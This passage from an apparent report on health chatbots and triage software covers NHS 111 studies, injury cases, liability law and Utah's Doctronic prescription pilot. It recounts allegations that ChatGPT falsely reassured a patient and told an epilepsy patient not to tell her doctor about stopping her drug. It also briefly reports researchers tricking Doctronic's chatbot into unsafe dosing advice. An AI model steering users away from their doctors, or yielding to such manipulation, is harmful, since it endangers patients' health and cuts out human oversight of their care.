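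Not all 310 should be counted as mistakes, because COVID-19 often worsened after several days and a caller could be only mildly ill on the day of the call. Also, 225 of them were due a further, non-urgent assessment, while the other 85 were only advised to look after themselves. But when Marincowitz and colleagues used each patient's last call before the bad outcome instead of the first, the share treated as urgent rose only to 77.3 percent. Later deterioration therefore explains little of the shortfall, at least among patients who called again.

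Among the callers who later died or needed organ support, those who contacted the service three or more times had about four times the odds of having received non-urgent advice at first. The missed illness may partly explain the repeated calls, since people left at home who feel worse are likely to ring again. Either way, a second or third call is a useful warning, and the researchers passed this finding on to the service. A chatbot that kept no record of earlier conversations would miss the warning if the user started a new one.

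About 30 percent of the callers who died or needed organ support had no hospital admission on record during those 30 days, so a study of hospital patients alone would have missed them. Some may have been very frail and would not have gone to hospital anyway, so their deaths do not necessarily mean that the advice was wrong. The study also covers only one disease during a crisis, when the service was changing its questions every few weeks. It is more useful for showing how to measure safety than for estimating how safe an ordinary call is.

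### Babylon's claim to match doctors

NHS 111 presents its program as a way to direct people to care. Babylon, a London company with a symptom checker, claimed much more. In June 2018 it announced that its program had scored 81 percent on questions like those in the exam for British family doctors, for which the average pass mark had been 72 percent. It also reported that the program did about as well as seven doctors on written cases.

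Fraser, Coiera and Wong answered in The Lancet later that year, pointing out that doctors had entered the symptoms, although the program was for lay users, and that one doctor's poor results had skewed the comparison in the program's favor. They found no convincing evidence that the program would do better than doctors in any realistic situation, and thought it might do much worse. The first objection looks stronger since the Oxford experiment, in which chatbots did far worse when lay people supplied the information.

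Someone who had read about the exam result could easily have expected more from Babylon's programs than their terms offered. The health insurer Bupa gave its customers a version, and its *Symptom Checker* page states that the program is "not a substitute for a doctor" and is not intended for diagnosis.

The company collapsed in 2023, two years after investors had valued it at about $4 billion, and a new owner took over its British business. The failure was financial, so it is not evidence that the advice was bad. But a medical program needs people to keep it up to date, and a bankruptcy can remove them much faster than retirement does. Boden had already worried about programs that outlast the people who understand them.

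### How many people ask chatbots, and why

Chatbots have reached far more people than Babylon did. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. That figure includes people who asked about diet and exercise, so it does not measure how many were deciding whether they needed a doctor.

Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organization, in which 32 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41 percent said that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional. That is about 13 percent of all adults. This group includes people who then made an appointment, so the share who used a chatbot in place of a doctor must be lower, unless many of those people gave other reasons.

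Hua and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five were about someone's symptoms or condition. Questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed. Some of these users would probably otherwise have waited until morning or gone to an emergency department.

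*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) reports interviews with 48 people in China who had asked a chatbot about symptoms. They commonly used it before they had a diagnosis, to judge how serious the problem was and to look after themselves in the meantime. In a separate survey of 546 people, those who rated the chatbot's explanations highly tended to say it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. But each person gave both answers, and nobody checked whether the judgments were sensible. The survey also accepted only people who had seen a health professional in the past six months, so it left out users who had avoided doctors altogether.

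### Whether users do what the program recommends

For years there was almost no evidence on whether users followed the advice. The 2019 review *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* found one study, from the Netherlands, that had asked users of a website what they did. Of the 35 people who answered the follow-up questions, 20 said they had followed the advice.

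Infermedica, which makes the free symptom checker Symptomate, has since published a much larger set of answers, but they cover only what users intended to do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) covers 116,890 completed sessions from January to August 2025. Visitors could choose a questionnaire or a chatbot. Both used the same program to work out the likely illness and the right level of care, but the chatbot also used an LLM to turn the user's own words into symptoms the program could use. Afterwards, users could say what they planned to do.

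| Program's recommendation | Intended to follow it: questionnaire | Intended to follow it: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 61.9% | 85.4% |
| Ordinary appointment | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| Appointment within 24 hours | 33.1% | 30.6% |
| Go to the emergency department | 10.5% | 23.7% |
| Call an ambulance | 4.9% | 11.5% |

The chatbot looks more persuasive than the questionnaire where the advice was most or least urgent, but the comparison is weak. Only 5.9 percent of those who completed the questionnaire answered the survey, against 31.2 percent of those who completed the chatbot's interview. Almost half of the people who started with the chatbot gave up before it made a recommendation. Those who finished and answered the survey were probably the ones who liked it most. The researchers, who include Infermedica staff, acknowledge these problems.

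The low figures in the bottom two rows are harder to dismiss, because they appear with both versions. Most people advised to call an ambulance did not plan to. The 2019 review describes a similar pattern in English pilots of online triage, where people advised to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department often planned to see a family doctor instead. Some of these users may have been right. A website for the general public produces many false alarms, and no clinician reviewed the Symptomate sessions to check which alarms were correct. But if users ignore most alarms, they will probably ignore some correct ones too, and a more accurate program would help them only if they believed it.

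NHS 111 partly avoids this problem because the call handler arranges the ambulance, so the patient does not have to decide to call one after reading a screen. This may be one of the most useful things the handler does, although it requires no medical knowledge.

People seem more willing to follow a chatbot's advice when less is at stake. In a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues with about 2,300 British adults, participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75 percent of them later said they had followed its advice. The advice did not lastingly improve their well-being. The participants were not looking for help with a sudden symptom, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether chest pain can wait.

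In *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 25 patients in China keep diaries of their dealings with chatbots and doctors for four weeks. One woman with an inflamed ear asked two chatbots about it, and both urged her to have the ear examined. She wrote that she "immediately decided to go to the hospital". Another woman, whose doctor could not explain her fever, got a long list of possible causes from a chatbot and ruled them out one by one at home. She recovered without a diagnosis.

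Of the 587 diary entries that described a consultation, 478 involved only a chatbot. This suggests that patients ask chatbots many questions they would never take to a doctor, such as what to eat after an operation. But the share is probably lower in ordinary life. Participants received $1.50 only for days with a consultation, and asking a chatbot was the easiest way to have one to report. They were also mostly young and well educated, and all had expected to visit a doctor several times that month.

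### The people nobody traces

People choose whether to use each of these services, so comparing users with non-users can mislead, as it would have in the Sichuan experiment. Marecka and colleagues weighted their figures by age and sex, but this cannot correct for a reluctance to see doctors, which nobody measured.

In 2022, nearly 3.7 million callers to NHS 111, or about 18 percent, hung up before they reached a call handler, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*. Some had probably recovered or found help elsewhere, but some may have been too ill to wait. If they then asked a chatbot, neither service would have a record of their contact with the other.

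The COVID-19 study could trace people who stayed at home because nearly every caller had an NHS number, which also appears in hospital and death records. A chatbot company usually has no such number. Symptomate did not record which country its users were in, and visitors to NHS 111 online do not have to give their names unless the website refers them to another service. Anonymity makes it easier to ask about an embarrassing symptom, but it also means that if a user is falsely reassured and dies at home, no record links the death to the advice.

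Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* describes My NHS GP, a tool in the NHS App that asks patients questions and directs them to a service. NHS England plans to offer it to more than 200,000 patients over the next year and to all users of the app by April 2028. Patients sign in with an account linked to their NHS number, so researchers could follow everyone the tool advises, including those it tells to stay at home. Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding* reports that telephone queues fell by 29 percent in the Sussex trial, while patients remained as satisfied as before. Shorter queues help patients who need to speak to someone, but queues may also have shortened because some people stopped calling when they should not have.

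## Reported injuries and what investigations found

When no record links a program's advice to what happened to the user, harm becomes known only if somebody notices and reports it. A doctor may write up an unusual case, or a health service may investigate a death. Since chatbots became common, some accounts have also come from patients or families who are suing. All these accounts can show how one piece of advice contributed to an injury, which studies of large groups seldom do.

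### The man who replaced table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbor was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. Bromide is poisonous in large amounts, and the bromide level in his blood was more than 230 times the upper limit of normal. During his first day in hospital he hallucinated and tried to escape. He recovered after three weeks of treatment.

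The man had studied nutrition in college. He had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him, but he could find advice only about eating less sodium. He decided to experiment on himself by giving up chloride instead. He told the doctors he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, though they thought the answer probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

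The doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, but they could not establish what he had typed or whether the chatbot had warned him. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account believable but does not prove what he read, because a chatbot's answer depends on the wording of the question and the earlier messages.

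Bromide may be a reasonable answer to a chemistry question. But a doctor would probably have asked what the substitute was for, and would have objected once the man said he planned to eat it. He had no one to notice the missing question or judge the advice. It is less clear what he would have done without ChatGPT. He was already searching on his own, and might have tried another substitute or given up.

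Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. The man might not have thought this applied to him, since he was changing his diet and did not think he was ill.

### The call about William Mead

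William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of blood poisoning on December 14, 2014, after a chest infection. At about 4 p.m. the previous day, his mother had phoned NHS 111 because he was vomiting more and seemed unusually tired. A call handler spent 14 minutes asking her the questions in the NHS Pathways program, which recommended a consultation with a health professional within six hours.

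NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) gives a much fuller account than the doctors in the bromide case could, because the investigators had a transcript of the call. The table shows four points at which William's mother gave information that did not fit the question she was asked.

| Question in the program | His mother's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is he fighting for every breath? | No, but his breathing was slightly more labored | The handler did not ask enough about it |
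| Is he limp or floppy? | Not floppy, but limp, and his arm flopped down if lifted | The handler did not ask more |
| Has he been crying for over an hour? | For 45 minutes, but he was calmer now and "just staring into space" | "No" was acceptable, but the handler did not ask about the staring |
| Has he had a fever for three days, or has it come back after three days? | He had had one for a day and a half, and it was now lower than expected | The program did not treat a sudden fall in temperature as a warning |

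A rapid fall from a high temperature can be a sign of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had no question about this, so even a handler who followed the script would have missed it. The investigators thought the handler should have asked more about the other answers, recognized that the call was complex, and brought in a clinician. But handlers were trained not to deviate from the questions, while also being expected to probe unclear answers. William was crying in the background throughout the call. A clinician might have recognized the sound of a child in distress, but the handler had no training in this and the program did not cover it.

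The handler also recorded William's pain inconsistently. He or she entered "severe pain" in the opening notes, although William's mother had not said this, and later answered "no" to the question about abdominal pain. A "yes" would have shortened the time limit to two hours. The investigators believed that a doctor who phoned within that time would have heard William crying and sent him to hospital. This is uncertain, because nobody knows whether he would still have been crying then. A doctor did phone at 6:52 p.m., less than three hours after the call to NHS 111, and the shorter limit would have brought that conversation forward by about 40 minutes.

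William Mead's mother spoke to a doctor after the NHS 111 call, although the BBC's *NHS 111 'missed chances to save sepsis baby William Mead'*, which covered an earlier version of the investigation, describes that call as the final one. The doctor asked whether she would like to bring William to a clinic, and when she asked for his professional opinion, he advised letting William sleep. He could not see the child or his medical records, and the investigators thought most family doctors would have drawn the same conclusion from that conversation. Another doctor had examined William the day before, when his temperature was 40 °C, but had not measured his heart rate. The investigators concluded that this doctor should have sent him to hospital.

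During the NHS 111 call, nobody collected the findings properly or noticed what the program had failed to ask. Doctors assessed William both before and after the call, but he still died. A doctor who phones about a sleeping child has little more to go on than the call handler had. The investigators thought William would probably have survived if staff had acted on any of the several opportunities they missed, so the program was only one of the causes.

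The program's owners could at least correct it for every later caller. NHS England (2016) accepted that it needed to review how well NHS Pathways detected sepsis, and delayed a new version to include changes for babies and toddlers. That version came into use in May 2016, 17 months after William died.

### False reassurance and an abandoned treatment

Scott Winters, then a pastor in Florida, spent months in 2025 asking GPT-4o about dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. According to his lawsuit, the chatbot told him to stay at home and rest in a recliner. Quartz (2026) reports that it told him he would need to have eight to ten more episodes before the problem was serious enough to see a professional. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, the chatbot allegedly replied that it was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that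 blocks an artery in the lung, and he nearly died.

A tender groin in someone who has barely moved for weeks should make a doctor think of a clot in the leg, which can travel to the lungs. The doctor could then examine the leg and order a scan. No one was there to examine Winters or judge the chatbot's reassurance. But he did have doctors, since he had been asking the chatbot about his diagnoses and test results. The chatbot seems to have replaced care he could have had.

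It is less clear how the advice harmed him, and only his medical records could help settle this. In *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement released by his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, Winters said that he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks and that ChatGPT wrongly attributed them to something else. That would mean the chatbot delayed the diagnosis of clots he already had, although resting could have made them worse. FindLaw reports that one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism on the weeks of rest, which would mean the advice helped to cause it.

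An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), said that treating chatbots as the only cause of people's medical decisions oversimplifies the problem. That caution is fair, since the case is known mainly from one side's lawyers. But the lawsuit alleges that the chatbot's early replies advised the man to consult a professional and its later ones did not. If so, a test that sends a single message, as most vignette tests do, would have recorded only the safer behavior.

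Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle with epilepsy, had taken the drug lamotrigine for several years. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that she was having trouble with her memory and speech. She was about to lose her job and feared these problems would make it hard to find another, so she asked ChatGPT to help her reduce the dose. According to her parents' lawsuit, the chatbot wrote a schedule for stopping the drug over about 25 days and later sped it up. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) adds that she went from 400 milligrams a day to none.

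Wan had seizures as she cut the dose, and the chatbot allegedly told her that her symptoms were part of recovery. She died in February 2026. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medication as prescribed. So the finding is consistent with the parents' claim that stopping the drug contributed to her death, but does not prove it.

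Journalists at *The New York Times* found at least 158 questions in Wan's chat logs about her concerns with the reduction. The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors, but usually didn't, and at one point it allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. Wan had a doctor who could have discussed whether she should stop the drug at all, tried to find out whether it was causing her memory problems, and taken the seizures as a reason to reconsider. If the allegation is true, the chatbot gave her unchecked advice and also discouraged her from having her doctor check it.

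OpenAI responded that its newer versions are better at recognizing situations that need urgent attention, according to the Israeli news report *Don't Tell the Doctor* (Guetta, 2026). Recognizing an emergency would have helped once the seizures began. But the plan to stop the drug was not an emergency when she first asked about it, and a triage test would not have covered it.

### When a chatbot finds what doctors missed

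In the best-known case of benefit, a boy had seen 17 doctors in three years for chronic pain. In 2023 the American television program *Today* reported that his mother had typed details of his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon looked at the scan and confirmed the diagnosis.

The mother gathered everything in one place, which is part of a doctor's job and which 17 busy specialists may not have done. But other doctors had ordered and described the scan, and the neurosurgeon judged the chatbot's suggestion before anyone acted on it. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can help a patient who still has access to doctors, but it provides little evidence about advice that nobody checks.

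Many suggestions that patients take to their doctors are wrong. A trainee doctor writing for Johns Hopkins Medicine describes a patient whose chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation because of one mildly abnormal test result. The doctor could correct the advice, and thought the chatbot had at least made the patient more involved in their own care. Such a false alarm causes some worry and takes up an appointment, but it would rarely make the news. Published successes therefore cannot be used to estimate how many patients receive a false alarm for each one correctly diagnosed.

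### Why nobody knows how often harm happens

OpenAI's figure of 230 million people a week means that even a very low risk could harm many people. At an invented rate of one case of serious harm per million people each week, the answers would seriously harm 230 people a week, or about 12,000 a year. Someone who asked every week would run a risk of about 1 in 19,000 over a year, so hardly any user or doctor would see enough cases to notice a pattern.

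Few of the 230 would appear in any report. The patient or a relative would have to suspect the chatbot and tell a doctor, who would have to think it worth recording. The man with bromide poisoning revealed what he had done only as his mind cleared, and his doctors wrote about him partly because the illness is now rare. If a chatbot tells someone with a heart attack to rest and the patient reaches hospital six hours late, the doctors see an ordinary heart attack. Lawsuits also leave out many cases, because they require a severe injury, a saved conversation and someone willing to sue.

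The number of known cases is therefore compatible with very different risks:

known cases = people who ask × share harmed × share of harms that become known

Suppose 12 cases of harm from a chatbot become known in a year. If that is one case in ten, the chatbot has harmed 120 people, and if it is one in a thousand, 12,000. Collecting more stories would not show which figure is closer unless somebody also measured the share of cases that goes unreported.

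Reported injuries can also include harm that a chatbot did not cause. If 5 in 1,000 users die each year from any cause, about 22,000 of the 230 million die in an average week. Many of them will have asked a chatbot about their symptoms, and some families will find a reassuring answer on the person's phone. Some of these answers will have delayed treatment that could have saved the person, but other deaths could not have been prevented. A count of harms also leaves out people who went to hospital sooner because of a chatbot's advice.

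Health services have their own systems for reporting incidents, but these too depend on someone suspecting a mistake. The local children's health service reported William Mead's death within ten days, but staff stopped the investigation because they understood that he had died of natural causes. It resumed only after an inquest in June 2015 identified missed opportunities. The investigators wrote that they would not have found all the causes without his parents' involvement.

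Investigators can also have trouble getting information about telephone advice. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman describes an earlier inquiry involving a call to NHS Direct. A patient safety manager sent the service three emails in March 2011 asking for its account of the call. Nobody read them until the recipient came back from leave at the end of the month, when it was too late to prepare a full report.

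Regulators collect reports about medical devices, including some software. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. In Britain, patients and doctors can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme. But according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in *eClinicalMedicine*, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT fall outside traditional medical device rules. Users can still complain, but it is unclear whether the company must report deaths and serious injuries.

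The AI Incident Database is a public website that covers chatbots and other AI systems and accepts submissions from anyone. Its entry on the bromide case reproduces most of the doctors' article. The database is useful for finding examples of the same mistake, but not for counting injuries, because it misses cases that nobody has noticed and may list several articles about one patient.

The COVID-19 study of NHS 111 checked callers against hospital and death records, so it could find mistakes that nobody had reported. This is harder with chatbots, because the company that holds the conversations usually does not know which users became ill, and hospitals cannot see the conversations. Emergency departments could start by asking a random sample of patients whether they had consulted a chatbot, what it had advised and how long they had waited as a result. This would find some of the ordinary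 heart attacks that never become case reports, but it would miss people who followed advice to stay at home and died there.

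## Who answers for a mistake when no doctor has checked

In 1984 Michie and Johnston left open what would happen when a program made a mistake and no doctor had checked its work. American lawyers soon began discussing who would have to pay. Regulators had to settle the earlier question of whether a company needed permission to sell such a program.

### Negligence and product liability in the 1980s

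Mortimer (1989), in *Computer-Aided Medicine*, divided the cases by whether a doctor stood between the program and the patient. If a doctor used the program, the patient could sue the doctor for negligence, but would have to show that the doctor took less care than a competent colleague would have. The doctor could rely on a program as a navigator relies on a chart, but still had to use independent judgment. Mortimer thought courts might one day also hold doctors liable for ignoring a good program.

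A person who used a program at home would have no doctor to sue and no professional relationship with the program's designer. For these cases Mortimer favored strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it took every possible precaution. To prove negligence, an injured user would have to find the faulty step in a program they did not understand and show that somebody had been careless. A manufacturer knows the program better and can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers.

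Strict liability applies to products but not to services, and a medical program has features of both. Mortimer compared a program written for one hospital to a made-to-measure suit, and considered negligence the right standard for it. A program that a company copies and sells to thousands of households is more like a suit off the rack, and Mortimer would have applied strict liability to it, as to any other mass-produced product.

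However, this would have helped injured users less than it seems. Strict liability mainly covered manufacturing defects, where the copy sold differs from its design. For a design fault, the user had to show that a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to proving negligence. Mortimer gives the example of a program that suggests an antihistamine to someone with breathing trouble without first asking about asthma. The omission is a manufacturing defect if a programmer accidentally left out a question that the experts had supplied, and a design defect if the experts never thought of it. The missing question in NHS Pathways about a sudden fall in temperature, which William Mead's case exposed, would be a design defect. The distinction hardly works for an LLM, because nobody wrote a rule for its answer.

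Mortimer also set out the objection that strict liability might keep useful programs off the market, or leave the market to large companies that could insure themselves. This objection is strongest where users have no doctor, since a company pays for the injuries its program causes but gets no credit in court for those it prevents. But without liability, a company has less reason to look for dangerous errors before its customers find them.

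### How courts are treating chatbots

Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, make almost the same distinction as Mortimer. They cite a study in which ChatGPT found no interaction between the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid and the heart and blood pressure drug verapamil, although taking them together can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If the wrong answer appears in a doctor's prescribing software, the doctor is supposed to catch it. Under American law, a drug company that properly warns the doctor usually need not warn the patient, and the makers of such software may get similar protection. When a chatbot advises the patient directly, there is no doctor to pass on a warning, so its developer cannot rely on this defense.

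Courts have not settled what the patient would then have to prove. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies to continue, holding that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about defective design. The parties settled in January 2026, before a higher court could review the decision. The ruling came early in the case, which did not concern medical advice. It still helps patients because it weakens the argument that a chatbot provides only words or a service.

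Doctors may still be liable when a patient follows chatbot advice they never saw. Etkin and Joralemon argue that, as more patients use chatbots, a careful doctor may have to ask about chatbot use. Doctors already ask which drugs a patient takes, but the answer can leave out a drug the patient has stopped taking on a chatbot's advice. If Bowen Wan's doctors had asked about chatbot use, they might have learned of her plan to stop lamotrigine, although the chatbot allegedly advised her not to tell them.

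### What the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In a 1987 draft policy, it proposed to leave most expert systems alone if they allowed "competent human intervention" before they could affect anyone's health. A doctor who could compare the advice with their own judgment met this condition, so the draft relied on the doctor's check instead of the FDA's. A lay user would not obviously have counted as competent. The FDA never finalized the policy and withdrew it in 2005.

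Congress wrote a similar idea into law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that supports medical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

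Under this law, nurses as well as doctors can be health professionals, but patients cannot, so the same program may be exempt when a nurse uses it and a medical device when a patient does. This distinction fits the evidence from trials fairly well, since trained workers can examine a patient, unlike most lay users. But the fourth condition relies on professionals reviewing the program's reasoning when they are able to, and in Nairobi the clinical officers often made poor use of advice they were free to judge.

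In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. In the 2022 version, the agency expected exempt software to offer a professional several options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change helps companies that sell to clinicians, but it does not extend the exemption to software for patients. Etkin and Joralemon point out that the guidance assumes supervised clinical use.

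General chatbots mostly avoid device regulation because they aren't sold for a medical purpose. Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for such a purpose, which the FDA judges from the company's claims and other evidence, such as the design. A company that sells a program to assess chest pain has stated a medical purpose, but one that sells a general chatbot and tells users not to rely on it for diagnosis has not, even if far more people use the chatbot to assess chest pain. This distinction is harder to apply to ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI built for questions about health.

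### Europe and Britain

European Union law also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but it has no general exemption for software used by professionals. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A general chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose can fall outside these rules, as it can in the United States.

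Britain's rules still follow older European directives, which put much medical software in the lowest risk class. Makers of software in this class certify their own products. The class includes NHS Pathways, so a program in it can still have a significant influence on what happens to patients.

The EU has gone further than Britain on compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove that a product was defective, a court can presume a defect if one seems likely. This addresses the problem of proof that worried Mortimer. Britain has had strict product liability since 1987, but it remains unclear whether the law covers software that people download or use online.

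### How Utah plans to withdraw the doctor

Utah has allowed Doctronic, which runs a free medical chatbot and a telehealth service, to plan for prescription renewals without a doctor's check. The company began handling renewals for Utah residents in January 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

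The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Both sides signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The program may renew 192 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed them. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Many of the 192 are common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol or depression. The list includes vitamin E, but also apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

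A patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The program checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and overdue blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. The database protects against some errors by lay users, such as misremembering a dose. But the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a warning from its chairman, Alan Smith, that patients may still leave out part of their medical history, deliberately or not.

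The contract reduces the doctor's role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The company described the first phase differently to Fortune (2026), as 250 renewals for each category of medication. The difference matters because 250 patients in total might include only a handful who take apixaban.

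Finding no dangerous errors in the first phase would give limited reassurance. If 1.2 percent of renewals were dangerous, doctors checking 250 would still find none about one time in twenty. In the third phase, reviewers would see at most one renewal in ten, so a rare error could continue for a long time unless a patient or pharmacist noticed it.

### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. A doctor was still approving every renewal, so the pilot had not yet produced evidence about unchecked decisions.

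Over the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor accepted 97 percent of the recommended renewals. For the other 3 percent or so, neither doctor was ready to approve the renewal on the information the program had gathered. In the third phase, such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

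Doctronic rated the disagreements in the early months as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office. In *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, Utah officials said the doctors agreed with the program as often as they agreed with each other.

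These are encouraging results for a first test, but Doctronic's own doctors did the review. They also judged only what the program had recorded, so they could not have noticed a symptom that it never asked about. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The program referred the other 28 percent of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 percent of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the program to approve more renewals. That would help patients who are waiting for a safe drug, but it could let through some renewals that a doctor would have stopped. The company would have to measure both effects, and the second is much harder to measure once doctors no longer review every case.

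Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) also reports that security researchers tricked Doctronic into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. They used the company's public chatbot, not the Utah service, which has separate safeguards. The test is better evidence of what a determined user could do than of the risk to someone renewing a blood pressure drug.

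### Who is liable in Utah

Utah agreed not to take licensing action against Doctronic for prescription renewals that follow the contract. It gave similar protection to any doctor who is named as the prescriber, relies on the program and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any losses that the two state agencies involved suffer because of the pilot.

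Doctronic told Fortune that it has malpractice insurance covering the AI. At the same time, its terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, according to a summary of an article by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, in Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Utah later told the medical board that the terms had changed to clarify liability. Insurance makes it more likely that an injured patient could collect money, but only after winning a case or reaching a settlement. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that courts have not worked out who is accountable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet."

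An injured patient in Utah would have better evidence than most chatbot users. Doctronic knows who its patients are and must log each decision and send the state monthly reports. Patients also receive contact details for complaints to the state. However, the company has to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and the contract does not require it to follow up with patients. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the renewal appears in the pharmacy database, but the doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no alert. If the patient then has a bad reaction, that doctor might not connect it to Doctronic.

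### The dispute over the pilot

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the program. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the service was running. It argued that each renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor has to consider side effects, new drugs and whether the treatment still works. Without that review, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

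The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that patients would still need regular visits to a doctor. The first point defends the first phase well but does not apply to the third, which was the board's real concern. In May the board voted unanimously to ratify its letter, and the two sides later formed a joint working group.

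Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported the board, doubted that the review would be meaningful even while it lasted. Busy doctors may approve whatever the program recommends. The American College of Physicians also worried about too much trust in automated advice. Doctronic's doctors questioned 9 percent of the recommended renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically. But a reviewer who expects to agree may become less careful over time.

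Supporters compare the program with how doctors usually renew prescriptions. In its proposal, Doctronic argued that doctors often do so without any contact with the patient, and that most of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors. If so, a program that asks eight sets of questions could be more careful than a doctor in a hurry. A patient who would otherwise run out of a blood pressure drug might also be safer with an imperfect renewal than with none.

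No one yet knows whether many patients were in that position. After three months, the state had only anecdotes about benefits, such as service at night and in several languages. The pilot would need to compare its patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, and record missed doses and hospital visits in both groups. Mello also warns that the comparison should include what patients lose. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to see someone, and may then find another problem.

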